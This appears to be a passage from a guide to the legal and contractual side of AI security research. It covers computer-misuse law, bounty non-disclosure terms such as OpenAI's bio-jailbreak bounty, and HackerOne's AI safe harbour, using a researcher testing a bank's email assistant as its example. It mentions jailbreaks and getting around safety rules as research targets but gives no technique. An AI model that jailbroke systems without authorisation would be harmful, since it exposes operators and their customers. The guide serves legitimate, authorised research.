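The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a program or data without authorisation. Parliament passed it without a specific defence for good-faith research, so written permission from whoever controls the system is especially important there. In the EU, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentional access without right, and a 2022 directive, NIS2, requires each to appoint a team to coordinate disclosure. Neither gives researchers a general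 right to test other people's systems. Belgium protects researchers who follow certain rules, one of which is that they can't publish without the national cybersecurity agency's consent. A finder who published there after a fixed 90 days without that consent could lose the protection.

### Confidentiality in bounty programmes

A finder can also sign away the right to publish. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, up from $25,000, and successful applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covers all prompts, completions (the model's replies), findings and communications. There are good reasons to keep such a jailbreak secret, but a finder who is paid may have no public evidence of the work. Before applying, finders should ask when the duty of confidentiality ends and whether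 they may say they took part.

Anthropic's disclosure terms are less restrictive. CyberScoop reports that in them Anthropic tells finders not to reveal even a flaw's existence without notice from the company, but also says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That gives a finder a much better basis for negotiating a publication date.

### What a safe harbour can promise

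In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, exempt it from some restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne says the safe harbour covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safety rules, which an ordinary security safe harbour may not mention.

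Finders should still check each programme's page, because HackerOne switches on its older security safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to choose the AI version. Adopting the AI version also doesn't add systems to the programme's scope. If Tarn Valley invited tests of its website and adopted the AI safe harbour, Priya would need to check that the email assistant was in scope.

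Safe harbours also differ in who decides whether a finder acted in good faith. HackerOne says the company shouldn't decide this alone and can't withdraw protection retroactively. OpenAI's 2023 policy was stricter. It required unconditional disclosure and denied protection to anyone who reported a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". The rule was presumably meant to stop extortion, but a company could also apply it to a finder who politely said they would publish after 90 days. Finders who plan to set a deadline should get the company to accept it in writing before they start testing.

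HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Tarn Valley can authorise Priya to test its assistant, but it can't waive the rights of the company that hosts its search tool. If she builds a private copy of the assistant using her own account with the model's developer, the developer's terms apply to that account. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026) similarly requires anyone testing the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties.

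Tarn Valley's promise doesn't bind Ines Calder, the customer whose details leaked, or a data protection regulator. It doesn't bind prosecutors either, but it can still help Priya with them. The main computer-misuse offences depend on a lack of authorisation, and the bank's written permission is evidence that she was authorised. That permission should state which systems she may test, the dates, and what she must do if she comes across customers' data. The bank should also get its suppliers' consent before she sends the first email.
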